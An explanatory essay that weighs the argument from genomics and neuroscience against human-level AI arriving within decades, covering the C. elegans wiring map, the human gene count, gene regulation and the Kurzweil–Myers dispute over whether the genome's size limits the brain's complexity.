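# The argument from genomics and neuroscience against human-level AI within a few decades

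## The argument and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is an artificial intelligence system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Forecasts of when such a system will arrive range from a few years to never. In one of the best-known, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass all human capabilities, at about 2045. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves disputed that date in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011).

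Several biologists, neuroscientists and technologists have met forecasts like Kurzweil's with an argument from biology. Geneticists have read the human genome, and neuroscientists know many of the chemicals that pass signals between brain cells, yet neither body of knowledge explains how a person follows a conversation or plans a journey. If science cannot explain human thought, they reason, engineers are unlikely to build its equal soon. In steps:

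1. Building human-level AI requires knowing how the brain produces cognition, that is, how it perceives, remembers, reasons and uses language.
2. The genome and the chemistry of neurotransmitters do not supply that knowledge, because a gene's effect depends on its context.
3. The rest of neuroscience is far from supplying it, and advances slowly.
4. So human-level AI will not arrive within a few decades.

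The parts of this argument come from different writers. Allen and Greaves made a claim close to premise 1, that nobody can write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Philip Rubin made a broad version of the point about context in a commentary for *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He wrote that knowing how neurons, genes or words work at their most basic level may not be enough, because the setting they arise in also matters. His example was a chair, which is a seat to a person, a shelter from the rain to a mouse and something to crush to an elephant. On premise 3, the Cambridge cell biologist Dennis Bray observed in the same book that neuroscientists had no synapse-by-synapse description even of the olfactory bulb, a fairly orderly region that handles smell.

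This argument is often made alongside a stronger claim, that human-level AI will never be built. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013) reported that Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, said computers will never replicate the human brain and no engineering can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith make a book-length case against artificial general intelligence in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* discusses. The stronger claim needs different evidence. Slow progress in neuroscience, by itself, gives no reason to think the work cannot be finished. Showing that requires a barrier in principle, such as Nicolelis's claim that the brain is not computable. Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity might one day occur and denied only that it was near.

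The claim at issue here is the one about decades, and it is tied to a date. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was 34 years away when Allen and Greaves disputed it in 2011, and it is 19 years away in 2026.

### Genes, neurons and their numbers

A DNA molecule consists of two long strands wound around each other like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made of two of the four chemical units that geneticists write as A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C with G, so geneticists can work out one strand from the other and need to write down only one string of letters. One copy of the human genome, the complete set of a person's DNA, has about 3 billion base pairs, according to *Base Pair*, a reference entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

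A gene, in the traditional sense, is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a particular protein or set of proteins. Proteins are large molecules that form much of a cell's structure and do most of its chemical work. To make one, the cell copies the gene into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and then translates the RNA into protein. NHGRI estimates that humans have 20,000 to 25,000 genes, and recent counts find about 20,000 that code for proteins. According to NIGMS (2024), the general medical sciences institute of the US National Institutes of Health, these protein-coding genes make up under 2 percent of the genome.

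Virtually every cell in the body contains the whole genome, so a neuron and a liver cell carry the same DNA. They differ because they use different genes, at different times and in different amounts. Gene regulation, the control of this use, depends on the type of cell, signals from neighbouring cells and the cell's history. These factors are the context that premise 2 refers to. A biologist can usually work out from a gene's sequence which protein a cell could make, but not which cells will make it, when, or how it will affect a person's thinking.

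Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the nervous system. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms (British Neuroscience Association, 2003) and has 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that Paul Allen co-founded. That is about 29 neurons for every base pair in one copy of the human genome.

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse. The pulse travels down a long fibre to a synapse, the junction with another neuron, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptor proteins on the receiving neuron, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The effect depends on the receptor as much as on the chemical. Acetylcholine, for instance, makes arm muscles contract but slows the heart, because the two tissues have different receptors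 for it.

Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. They include serotonin and small protein fragments called neuropeptides. Some chemicals act in both ways, depending on where the brain releases them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that animal brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals and that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

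A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then does most of the tracing of neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The images show where neurons meet, but little about which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which receptors are on the receiving neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues count both among the details that a working model needs.

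### Three meanings of "replicating human cognition"

The claim that a machine cannot replicate human cognition may mean that scientists cannot explain cognition, that engineers cannot copy a brain, or that no machine can match what people do. An explanation is a theory of how the brain's activity gives rise to thought, and a copy reproduces a brain's workings part for part. Human-level AI, as defined above, means matching human performance, which requires neither an explanation nor a copy.

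In *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray (2011) distinguished copying the human brain from matching its performance. He thought machines could match human performance in any specified intellectual task within a decade, except for sentience, which nobody knew how to install. But he thought science was "still in the dark ages" when it came to reproducing a functional human brain. A single synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, and he considered it fatuous to represent them all with a line of code.

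Bray's longer chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* adds the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, answering questions full of puns and cultural allusions. Bray wrote that engineers who build such machines neither know nor care about neurophysiology, but he thought brain science could still be useful to them. Machines still fell short at dealing flexibly with their surroundings and at doing several things at once, and he suspected that a remedy might need hardware closer to the machinery of living cells.

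Explaining a brain and copying one are harder to keep apart, and Bray's chapter drew a reply about the difference from Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who advocates copying brains into computers. Bray had described a talk in which Terry Sejnowski declared that the reverse engineering of the brain was within reach. A man with ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons, then asked why his illness remained incurable if scientists understood these cells so well. Koene answered that repair is a different and probably harder task than replication, since engineers can design integrated circuits but replace a faulty one rather than mend it. In his view, Bray's objections concerned what it takes to understand the brain's overall strategy well enough to build similar systems, and did not settle what it takes to record the data from one particular brain and reproduce its function.

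### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction between simulating a brain and emulating one that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal processes that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same causal processes, at a stated level of detail.

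They explain the difference with a diary. A large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, may convincingly imitate a person's style and opinions after being trained on everything they have written in a diary. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because it does not hold the writer's memories. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct something as complicated as the writer's brain, since a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

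Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they reproduce some aspects of human behaviour with a different architecture.

The definition of an emulation depends heavily on the words "at a stated level of detail." One model might represent each neuron as a single point that fires or stays silent, another might divide it into compartments with their own electrical properties, and a third might simulate individual molecules. Nobody yet knows which level is enough. A model can be an emulation and still be inaccurate, because the report treats accuracy as a separate question, to be measured against the living brain. It reserves "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the original's neurons.

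### Three routes to human-level AI

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a numbered summary of Allen and Greaves's argument, lists three ways to obtain the software for human-level AI. Researchers could gain a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.

On the understanding route, scientists first work out how the brain produces cognition, and engineers then build a machine on the same principles. Kurzweil favoured a version of this route. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* quotes his plan to reverse-engineer the brain, capture its principles of operation and implement them on sufficiently powerful computers. So someone who expects human-level AI soon can also give brain science a central place.

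The copying route is to scan a brain and run an emulation based on the scan, with or without a theory of how the brain thinks. Koene compared this to reproducing a masterpiece speck by speck rather than painting a new version in broad strokes. He wrote that a full understanding of brain and mind was neither a prerequisite nor a goal.

The engineering route covers any method that works, whether or not it resembles the brain. Ideas from neuroscience may help, as they did with artificial neural networks. These networks began in the 1940s as a simplified mathematical model of nerve cells and, in Bray's judgement, kept only a superficial likeness to them. Kurzweil himself granted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions, in the reply to Allen reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

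The premises apply to some of these routes more than others. Premises 2 and 3 apply fully to the understanding route because they concern the knowledge it depends on. If genetics and neuroscience will not produce a theory of cognition for a long time, nobody will build human-level AI from one in that time.

The claim about genes in premise 2 has little force against copying a brain, because a scan records the wiring the brain already has and nobody needs to derive it from the genome. The claim about slow neuroscience has more force. A scan yields a structure, but running it also requires knowing how the parts behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. Copying may therefore require a good deal of knowledge about neurons, synapses and neuromodulators, even if it doesn't require a theory of thought.

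Premises 2 and 3 apply to the engineering route only if premise 1 is true, that is, if building human-level AI requires knowing how the brain produces cognition. Engineers would then have to wait for that knowledge whatever method they prefer. Otherwise, a gap in brain science does not determine when they will succeed, and anyone defending step 4 has to show in some other way that engineering and copying will be slow. Allen and Greaves tried to do this when they argued against all three routes.

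## Complete maps of a worm's neurons and the human genome (1986 to 2004)

Between 1986 and 2004, biologists completed a map of a small worm's neurons and synapses and a sequence of the human genome. Both bear on premise 2, the claim that the genome and the brain's chemistry do not explain cognition.

### Mapping the worm

Sydney Brenner, a South African-born biologist at Cambridge, helped to discover how genes carry information and then turned to the nervous system. As Emmons recounts in *The beginning of connectomics* (2015), Brenner wanted an animal that was easy to breed for genetics, had some interesting behaviour, and was small enough for an electron microscopist to map every synapse. He chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent soil worm one millimetre long. A complete wiring diagram would let him study separately how genes specify the structure of the nervous system and how that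 structure produces behaviour. He did not expect either question to have a simple answer, and wrote in 1973 that behaviour is "very remote from the elementary actions of genes".

White, Southgate and colleagues published the map in 1986 in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. The team used an electron microscope to photograph slices of worm about 50 nanometres thick. They tried to trace the neurons by computer, but their machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they did most of the work by hand on about 8,000 prints. Eileen Southgate, a technician, marked each nerve fibre with a coloured number and followed it from print to print. The team listed every synapse twice, once under each of the two cells it connected, and rechecked any that appeared only once. The project took 15 years, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimated its cost at about $16,500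 per neuron, or roughly $5 million in all.

The hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons, which White and colleagues sorted into 118 classes. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly from one cell to another.

The published diagram is a composite of several worms, including a male for part of the body, and it works only because the neurons are so alike from one worm to the next. When biologists later made the neurons of living worms glow, they found just one tracing error, according to Emmons. But *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a later reconstruction, describes a major gap in the original map's connections for the ventral cord, the nerve bundle that drives crawling.

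### What the wiring explained

The clearest success was explaining the worm's response to touch. A worm stroked gently near the head backs away, and one stroked near the tail moves forward. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston suspected that the worm senses touch through a few neurons that run just under the skin and contain unusually thick internal fibres. When they killed these cells with a laser, the worms stopped reacting to the stroke of an eyebrow hair.

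The wiring diagram then let researchers trace the signal from the touch neurons to the motor neurons. The touch neurons near the head connect to the circuit for backward movement, and those near the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement. In each circuit, a few large interneurons, cells that link other neurons, drive the motor neurons of the ventral cord. Other motor neurons appeared to relax the muscles on one side while the muscles on the opposite side contracted, which would produce the worm's wave-like crawl.

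Even here, the diagram was not enough without other experiments. Researchers used it to choose which cells to test, then confirmed the cells' roles with the laser. Evidence that some of the motor neurons were inhibitory came from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm about a hundred times longer, whose neurons were large enough for electrodes.

The diagram was harder to interpret in the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres around the throat on which most of the worm's behaviour depends, including its search for food and its avoidance of danger. Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent there, because the neurons are so heavily cross-connected that a signal could pass from almost any one to almost any other in a few steps. Better analysis has since helped. In 2012 Emmons's laboratory published a map of the male's tail that included the size of each connection, and mathematical methods for studying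 networks revealed functional sub-circuits in it. So the difficulty came partly from how biologists had analysed the wiring and partly from what electron micrographs cannot show.

### What the map left out

Electron micrographs do not show a synapse's sign, which is whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A circuit can behave in opposite ways depending on the signs of its synapses. White and colleagues graded each connection from 1 to 4 by prominence, based mainly on the number and size of its synapses, but they did not measure its strength.

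The wiring diagram left out all signals that travel outside synapses. White and colleagues warned that some neuropeptides appeared to act over considerable distances. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) estimated how much was missing for the monoamines, a group of neuromodulators that includes serotonin and dopamine. They drew a connection from each neuron that releases a monoamine to each neuron that has a receptor for it. Only 80 of the 1,940 connections coincided with a synapse or gap junction, so about 96 percent were absent from the wiring diagram.

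For example, only two neurons in the network release tyramine, another monoamine. Of the 114 neurons that have receptors for it, only seven receive a synapse from a tyramine-releasing cell. The other 107 can respond only to tyramine that drifts to them from elsewhere.

These are possible connections, inferred mostly from which genes are active in which cells. Bentley and colleagues assumed that any neuron with the right receptor could respond at any distance, so the true number of working connections may be lower. But experiments have shown serotonin and dopamine acting at long range in the worm, so the general point holds whatever the exact number. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of a further network, formed by neuropeptides. The first large-scale measurements of how signals spread among the worm's neurons came in 2023.

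### The human gene count

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Its supporters promised a great deal. James Watson, its first director at the US National Institutes of Health, told *Time* in 1989 that our fate lies largely in our genes. The Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert imagined a person holding up a compact disc of their sequence and calling it a human being. When President Clinton announced the first draft in June 2000, he predicted a revolution in the treatment of most diseases.

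Medical results came slowly. About ten years after the Human Genome Project ended, the science writer John Horgan complained in Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense* that the project had produced no significant medical breakthrough and that the United States had not approved any gene therapy for sale. Since 2017, however, US regulators have approved several gene therapies for inherited diseases.

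The low number of genes surprised biologists sooner. Textbooks of the 1990s often gave 100,000, and published estimates in 2000 ranged from about 35,000 to 120,000. In February 2001 the public project estimated 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes. Celera, a company that had competed with the project to sequence the genome, reported strong evidence for about 26,600 and weaker evidence for another 12,000. Geneticists had been betting on the total since 2000, and in 2003 Lee Rowen won with the lowest guess, 25,947. In 2004 the project's paper on the finished sequence lowered the range to 20,000 to 25,000, and later counts settled near 20,000.

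The worm has nearly as many genes as a human. When biologists published its genome in 1998, they predicted that it had about 19,100 protein-coding genes, although it has only 302 neurons. If each trait had its own gene, humans should need far more genes than a worm, because they have vastly larger brains and can speak. Craig Venter, who led Celera, told *The Observer* in 2001 that humans did not have enough genes for biological determinism to be right.

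Venter's conclusion went further than the count supports. A count of 20,000 shows that the number of genes is a poor guide to how complicated an animal is, and it drew attention to how cells use the genes they have. It does not show that genes have little influence. Geneticists already knew that many genes can affect one trait and that one gene can affect many traits, so even a count of 100,000 would not have meant that each trait had its own gene.

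### How context changes what a gene does

A gene affects a cell only if the cell copies it into RNA. Transcription factors, proteins that attach to particular stretches of DNA, largely control this copying by raising or lowering a gene's activity. Many of them attach to enhancers, stretches of DNA that may lie far from the genes they control. A cell makes many RNA copies of a gene only when it contains the right combination of transcription factors.

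The enhancer that activates the gene *Sonic hedgehog* in the limbs is about a million base pairs away from it, inside a different gene. In 2005 Sagai and colleagues deleted this enhancer in mice. The animals failed to form the outer parts of their limbs, although the gene's own sequence was intact and the gene still worked elsewhere in the body.

The same gene, *Sonic hedgehog*, also illustrates signalling between cells. Its protein leaves the cell that makes it and acts on neighbours, affecting several traits rather than one. In the embryo's spinal cord, cells closer to the source receive more of the protein, and the different doses lead them to become different kinds of neuron. In a developing limb, the protein helps determine the number and identity of the digits. Mice without it develop a single central eye and a badly malformed brain.

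The worm depends less on such signals than most animals do. Sulston killed individual cells in developing worms to see whether their neighbours would develop differently. Usually they did not, though in a few cases a neighbour took on a different fate. A cell's ancestry matters more in the worm, but ancestry is also context, because it determines much of what is already inside the cell.

Brenner's search for behavioural genes shows how often one gene serves many tissues. His group studied mutant worms with uncoordinated movements, hoping to find genes that build the nervous system. Biologists have since identified the proteins made by all 30 genes in that first survey. Emmons reports that eight are components of synapses, but 11 are found in every cell of the body. Mutations affecting those 11 proteins disrupted movement even though the proteins are not specific to it.

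### Dscam1 and its 38,016 forms

A single gene can also yield more than one protein. Most genes in complex organisms consist of coding segments, called exons, separated by stretches that the cell removes from the RNA copy. The cell can join different combinations of exons to make different proteins, a process called alternative splicing.

The extreme case is *Dscam1*, a fruit fly gene that helps to wire the nervous system. Schmucker and colleagues described its splicing in 2000. At four places in the RNA the cell has to choose one exon from a set of alternatives, and the sets contain 12, 48, 33 and 2 exons. The number of possible proteins is therefore:

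12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016

That is almost three times the roughly 13,600 genes then estimated for the whole fly. The last choice affects only the part that anchors the protein in the cell's membrane. The other three shape the part that faces outward, which can take 12 × 48 × 33 = 19,008 forms.

The variety lets a neuron recognise its own branches. Each neuron makes a small and partly random selection of the forms, and each form binds strongly only to identical copies. When two branches of the same neuron touch, their matching proteins bind and the branches then move apart, so the neuron spreads out instead of clumping. Branches of different neurons rarely match, so they can cross freely.

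A rough calculation shows why the number has to be large. Suppose each neuron made 20 outward-facing forms at random, with every form equally likely. Two neurons would then have about a 2 percent chance of sharing at least one. If the fly had only 100 forms, the chance would be about 99 percent, and neurons would constantly respond to their neighbours' branches as if they were their own. Experiments support this account. In 2007, researchers forced different neurons to make the same form, and their branches avoided one another.

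Someone with the complete sequence of *Dscam1* can list all 38,016 proteins it can encode but cannot tell which ones a particular neuron will make. The gene is not typical, so the number of human proteins can't be estimated by multiplying the human gene count by a figure like this. The human version of *Dscam1* does not splice this way, and vertebrate neurons recognise themselves mainly with a different family of proteins. Around 95 percent of human genes with several exons produce more than one RNA version, but biologists disagree about how many of those versions are useful.

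### FOXP2 and the "language gene"

The best-known attempt to tie a human mental ability to one gene began with a London family called KE. About half of its members across three generations had severe trouble with speech. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik suggested that the affected relatives had lost specific rules of grammar, such as the one for forming plurals, and newspapers wrote about a "grammar gene". In 2001 Lai and colleagues found the cause, a change of one DNA letter in the gene *FOXP2*. Every affected member they tested carried the change, and none of the unaffected members did. The following year Enard and colleagues reported that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's at only two of its 715 positions, which encouraged talk of a gene that had given humans language.

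The label was wrong in several ways. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues had shown in 1995 that the affected members of the family also struggled to make precise movements of the mouth and face, and that they scored lower on average on non-verbal tests. The gene is active in the developing lungs, heart and gut, and other animals have versions of it. Mice without a working copy die within weeks of birth. Young zebra finches, which learn their songs by imitating adults, copied them inaccurately when researchers reduced the gene's activity in one brain area. Neanderthals had the same two changes as modern humans, so those changes cannot account for anything unique to our species.

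*FOXP2* makes a transcription factor, a protein that influences the activity of hundreds of other genes. Its discovery helped researchers study the biology of speech by looking at which genes it controls and in which neurons. But a fault in one gene can ruin speech without showing that the gene contains the ability to speak. Cutting a car's fuel line also stops the car, though driving depends on many other parts.

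### Lewontin, Keller and the reply

The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to gene-centred explanation well before the final count. In *The Triple Helix* (2000) he recalled hearing Brenner claim that he could compute an organism if he had its complete DNA sequence and a large enough computer. Lewontin thought this was impossible, because even an organism doesn't compute itself from its genes, but develops through an interaction of genes, environment and chance.

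He illustrated the effect of environment with an experiment on yarrow, a flowering plant. Botanists took cuttings from several plants and grew genetically identical pieces of each at low, middle and high elevations in California. The plant that grew tallest at one elevation was not the tallest at the others, so nobody could label a plant's genes as simply "tall" or "short". He illustrated the effect of chance with the bristles on a fruit fly. The left and right sides of a fly have the same genes and practically the same surroundings, yet often have different numbers of bristles.

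White and colleagues had found something similar in the worm. In one animal, a motor neuron on the right side lacked the branch that carried all of its connections to muscle, although the matching neuron on the left had it. They suggested that such accidents of development could cause non-genetic differences in worms' behavior.

In *The Century of the Gene* (2000), the historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller argued that the success of molecular biology had undermined its central concept, the gene. Biologists had once treated the gene as a single unit that was inherited, did a job in the cell and directed development. But because of splicing and regulation, a stretch of DNA can have many products, and the cell determines which are made. Keller concluded that the "program" for building an organism is spread across the DNA, RNA and proteins of a working cell, so it cannot be read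 from the DNA alone.

Neither critic denied that genes matter, and the evidence that they do is strong. Almost everyone who inherits 40 or more repeats of a three-letter sequence in the huntingtin gene will develop Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, if they live long enough. Mutations in the gene *ASPM* leave people with much smaller brains. Ordinary differences in cognitive ability, however, involve many genetic variants with tiny effects. The worm may be the best evidence for the influence of genes, because its genome builds nearly the same 302 neurons, with nearly the same connections, every time.

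A large and reliable effect can still take decades to explain. Worms with a faulty *unc-4* gene swim forward normally but curl up when they should reverse. John White, lead author on the 1986 map, found that some of their motor neurons for backward movement received signals from the forward circuit. According to Emmons, this result was not published until 1992, after another laboratory had discovered that *unc-4* codes for a transcription factor. Findings on the wiring faults in two other mutants that the Cambridge group had studied, *unc-30* and *unc-55*, were still being published in 2015.

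## The dispute over whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity (2005 to 2012)

Once geneticists knew how long the human genome was, Ray Kurzweil used its length to argue that the brain's design cannot be very complicated. He was answering people who thought a machine equal to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. His argument does not refute premise 2, because we can know the genome's length without understanding the genome. But if he was right, engineers would have to discover or invent only a limited amount.

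### The calculation

Kurzweil made the argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A press report carried by Gizmodo gave the 2010 version:

1. The genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each takes 2 bits to record, because there are four possible letters, so the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
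2. Much of the genome is repetitive, and lossless compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that is for the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. That is equivalent to about a million lines of code.

Step 1 is sound. Six billion bits is 750 million bytes, and the figure of 800 million bytes fits a slightly longer genome of 3.2 billion base pairs. Each person has two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

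Step 2 is wrong as stated. Lossless compression has to preserve every letter, and the best programs for compressing DNA shrink it by only about a fifth, which leaves roughly 600 million bytes. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, Kurzweil gave the example of a redundant sequence called Alu that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. But the copies of Alu have mutated separately over millions of years, and a lossless program must record all their differences. The same reply put the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than half Kurzweil's later estimate.

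A better argument for a number near 50 million bytes is to count only the DNA whose exact sequence matters. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so this DNA differs unusually little between species. By comparing species, Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection preserves about 8 percent of the human genome, or about 60 million bytes. The ENCODE project, a large survey of the genome, reported in 2012 that 80 percent of it had some biochemical function, which would give 600 million bytes. But ENCODE defined function very broadly, including DNA that a cell copies into RNA whether or not the copy does anything for the animal.

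Step 3 is a guess, because the genome doesn't divide neatly into a brain half and a body half. The brain uses most of the body's genes and shares most of those with other organs. An upper limit should include every gene the brain uses, so the full 50 million bytes is the safer figure.

Step 4 allows 25 bytes per line, a reasonable length for a line of code. But source code is repetitive too, and typically compresses to about a quarter of its size. If compressed code is compared with compressed DNA, Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are equivalent to about 4 million lines. Even if all these corrections raised his answer a hundredfold, it would still be far below trillions of lines.

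### Myers, Kurzweil and the press

Press reports confused the argument before anyone had answered it. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) gave a headline date of 2030 and said the work "may be just two decades away", while Gizmodo gave 2020. *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post from that September, traced the earlier date to a forecast Kurzweil had mentioned by Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain brain-modelling project. Wired also reported that the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. But the calculation covered the instructions for growing a brain, and simulating the finished organ could need far more code.

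PZ Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied to the press version in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He called its premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He argued that the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and that the brain develops through cell interactions, only a tiny fraction of which biologists understood. He compared the genome to data and the organism's development to the program.

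Myers illustrated this with proteins he had picked from a database. One of them, RHEB, is a small protein made of 184 amino acids. It switches on one group of proteins that starts protein production, and inhibits a pathway controlled by a second group. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the effects on the others, because they could not calculate it from the sequence. Myers added that even a perfect calculation from the sequence would be insufficient without the state of the rest of the cell and of neighbouring cells.

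He was right that nobody could work out a brain this way. He correctly predicted that in 2020 scientists would still be unable to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence. That year, though, the AI system AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the folded shapes of many proteins, which was great progress on a problem he had called an essential first step. But he misapplied the compression figure. He said that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes, as if every gene shrank by the same proportion as the genome. The savings come mostly from repeats and other dispensable DNA. RHEB's coding sequence takes 1,104 bits (184 amino acids × 3 bases × 2 bits), or 138 bytes, and Kurzweil's argument does not depend on compressing it further.

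Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, and had meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. He said he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and had used the genome only to set an upper limit on the amount of information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeated a more complicated module about a billion times.

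In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, on 21 August, Myers said he did not care about the difference between one decade and two, since Kurzweil had given no measure of how much neuroscientists knew or still had to learn. Kurzweil based his dates on exponential progress, which is no use without a starting point, whatever the size of the genome.

His main objection was that the amount of information that starts a process does not limit the result if later interactions keep adding more. He compared the brain to an Intel processor. The number of transistors in the processor can't be used to work out the size of the operating systems and games that run on it, and someone who built a perfect copy of the processor would still not have the game *Halo: Reach*.

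The analogy works for what a person learns, because a processor's software comes from programmers outside it, much as a person's French comes from other speakers. It works less well for the ability to learn French, which a person doesn't get from others after birth. Kurzweil's limit applied to what a child is born with, so to refute it Myers needed to show that a lot of information enters from outside before birth.

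Myers accepted that the cortex has similar elements repeated in broad arrays, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell, is as unique as a snowflake. The neurologist Steven Novella took this further in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He argued that describing one module and then writing "repeat a billion times" would not describe the cortex, because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body. He also doubted that a brain can be said to exist before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language.

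### A short program can have an intricate result

Kolmogorov complexity makes it possible to say which of these objections affect the limit. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed computer. For an object *x* and a computer *U*:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

The first million digits of pi look random, but a program of a few lines can print them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses looks much the same, but it almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

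An intricate object may have a short description. For example, a short program can produce the digits of pi because it contains a rule that the computer applies many times, rather than a list of the digits. In the same way, a few genes can control a process that billions of cells repeat, with different results depending on where each cell is.

A newborn's brain comes from the genome together with several other things, and its complexity can be no greater than the sum of theirs, plus a small constant for the program that combines them:

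K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and womb) + K(physics) + K(outside input) + K(chance) + constant

Kurzweil counted only the first term. So his limit depends on how large the others are.

The interactions between cells that Myers emphasised may be hopelessly difficult to understand or simulate, as he said, but they do not add information in Kolmogorov's sense. If a process follows fixed rules and takes in nothing from outside, anyone who knows the starting state, the rules and when to stop can reproduce the result. Specifying that stopping time to the nanosecond in a nine-month pregnancy takes about 55 bits.

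Random events in development leave even identical twins with differently wired brains. An exact description of one brain would have to record the outcomes of those events, which could take far more than 50 million bytes. But a program with a random number generator can produce a typical newborn brain rather than a particular one. That is enough for Kurzweil's purpose, though, as Myers noted, it would not be enough to copy Kurzweil's own brain.

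### The cell as the computer

The definition of Kolmogorov complexity refers to a fixed computer, and changing the computer changes the answer. A program written for machine A will run on machine B only with a translator, a further program that makes B behave like A. Its length has to be added to the total:

K on machine B ≤ K on machine A + the length of the translator

DNA does nothing on its own, and the genome is a program for a fertilised egg in a womb. To turn Kurzweil's 50 million bytes into a limit on computer code, one must add a translator that reproduces the relevant chemistry and the egg's initial state. This is the best version of Myers's objection. A commenter on *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* asked what else would have to come with the DNA, and mentioned mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy.

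Some of these additions are small. Mitochondrial DNA amounts to only about 4,000 bytes, and the basic equations of physics and chemistry fit on a few pages. The genome encodes the proteins that make up much of the cell's machinery, although the egg needs working copies from the mother before it can read the genome. The information in the arrangement of the egg's molecules is harder to estimate, and nobody has measured how much of it matters to the brain. It would probably have to be very large to bring the total near trillions of lines, and eggs pass on little variable information compared with DNA.

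Such a program would be useless in practice, because it would have to follow the molecules in billions of cells for months, and no computer could finish. Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length, not how long it takes to run.

*Complexity of Intelligence* tried to avoid the translator altogether. It accepted that simulating a brain might take more than 50 million bytes, and claimed only that some program of that size could match the brain's abilities. If a fraction *f* of possible programs are intelligent, it takes about log₂(1/f) bits to specify one of them. The argument therefore depends on whether intelligent programs are much more common among those written in DNA than among those written for computers. DNA is very good at some tasks, such as making proteins fold, because physics carries them out. The paper saw no reason why DNA should have a similar advantage at reasoning,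 and concluded that an intelligent program of 50 million bytes "overwhelmingly" probably exists.

That claim is too confident, because the author had no way to estimate either fraction, and finding no reason for a difference does not show that there is none. Still, the argument moves the dispute from copying a brain to matching its performance, which is what human-level AI requires.

### What a newborn has and what an adult knows

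The genome's size cannot limit how much an adult knows. In 2006 Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate one eye delivers 50 million bytes in 40 seconds. The brain discards nearly all of this input, but even a tiny fraction of it, kept over twenty years, would exceed the information in the genome.

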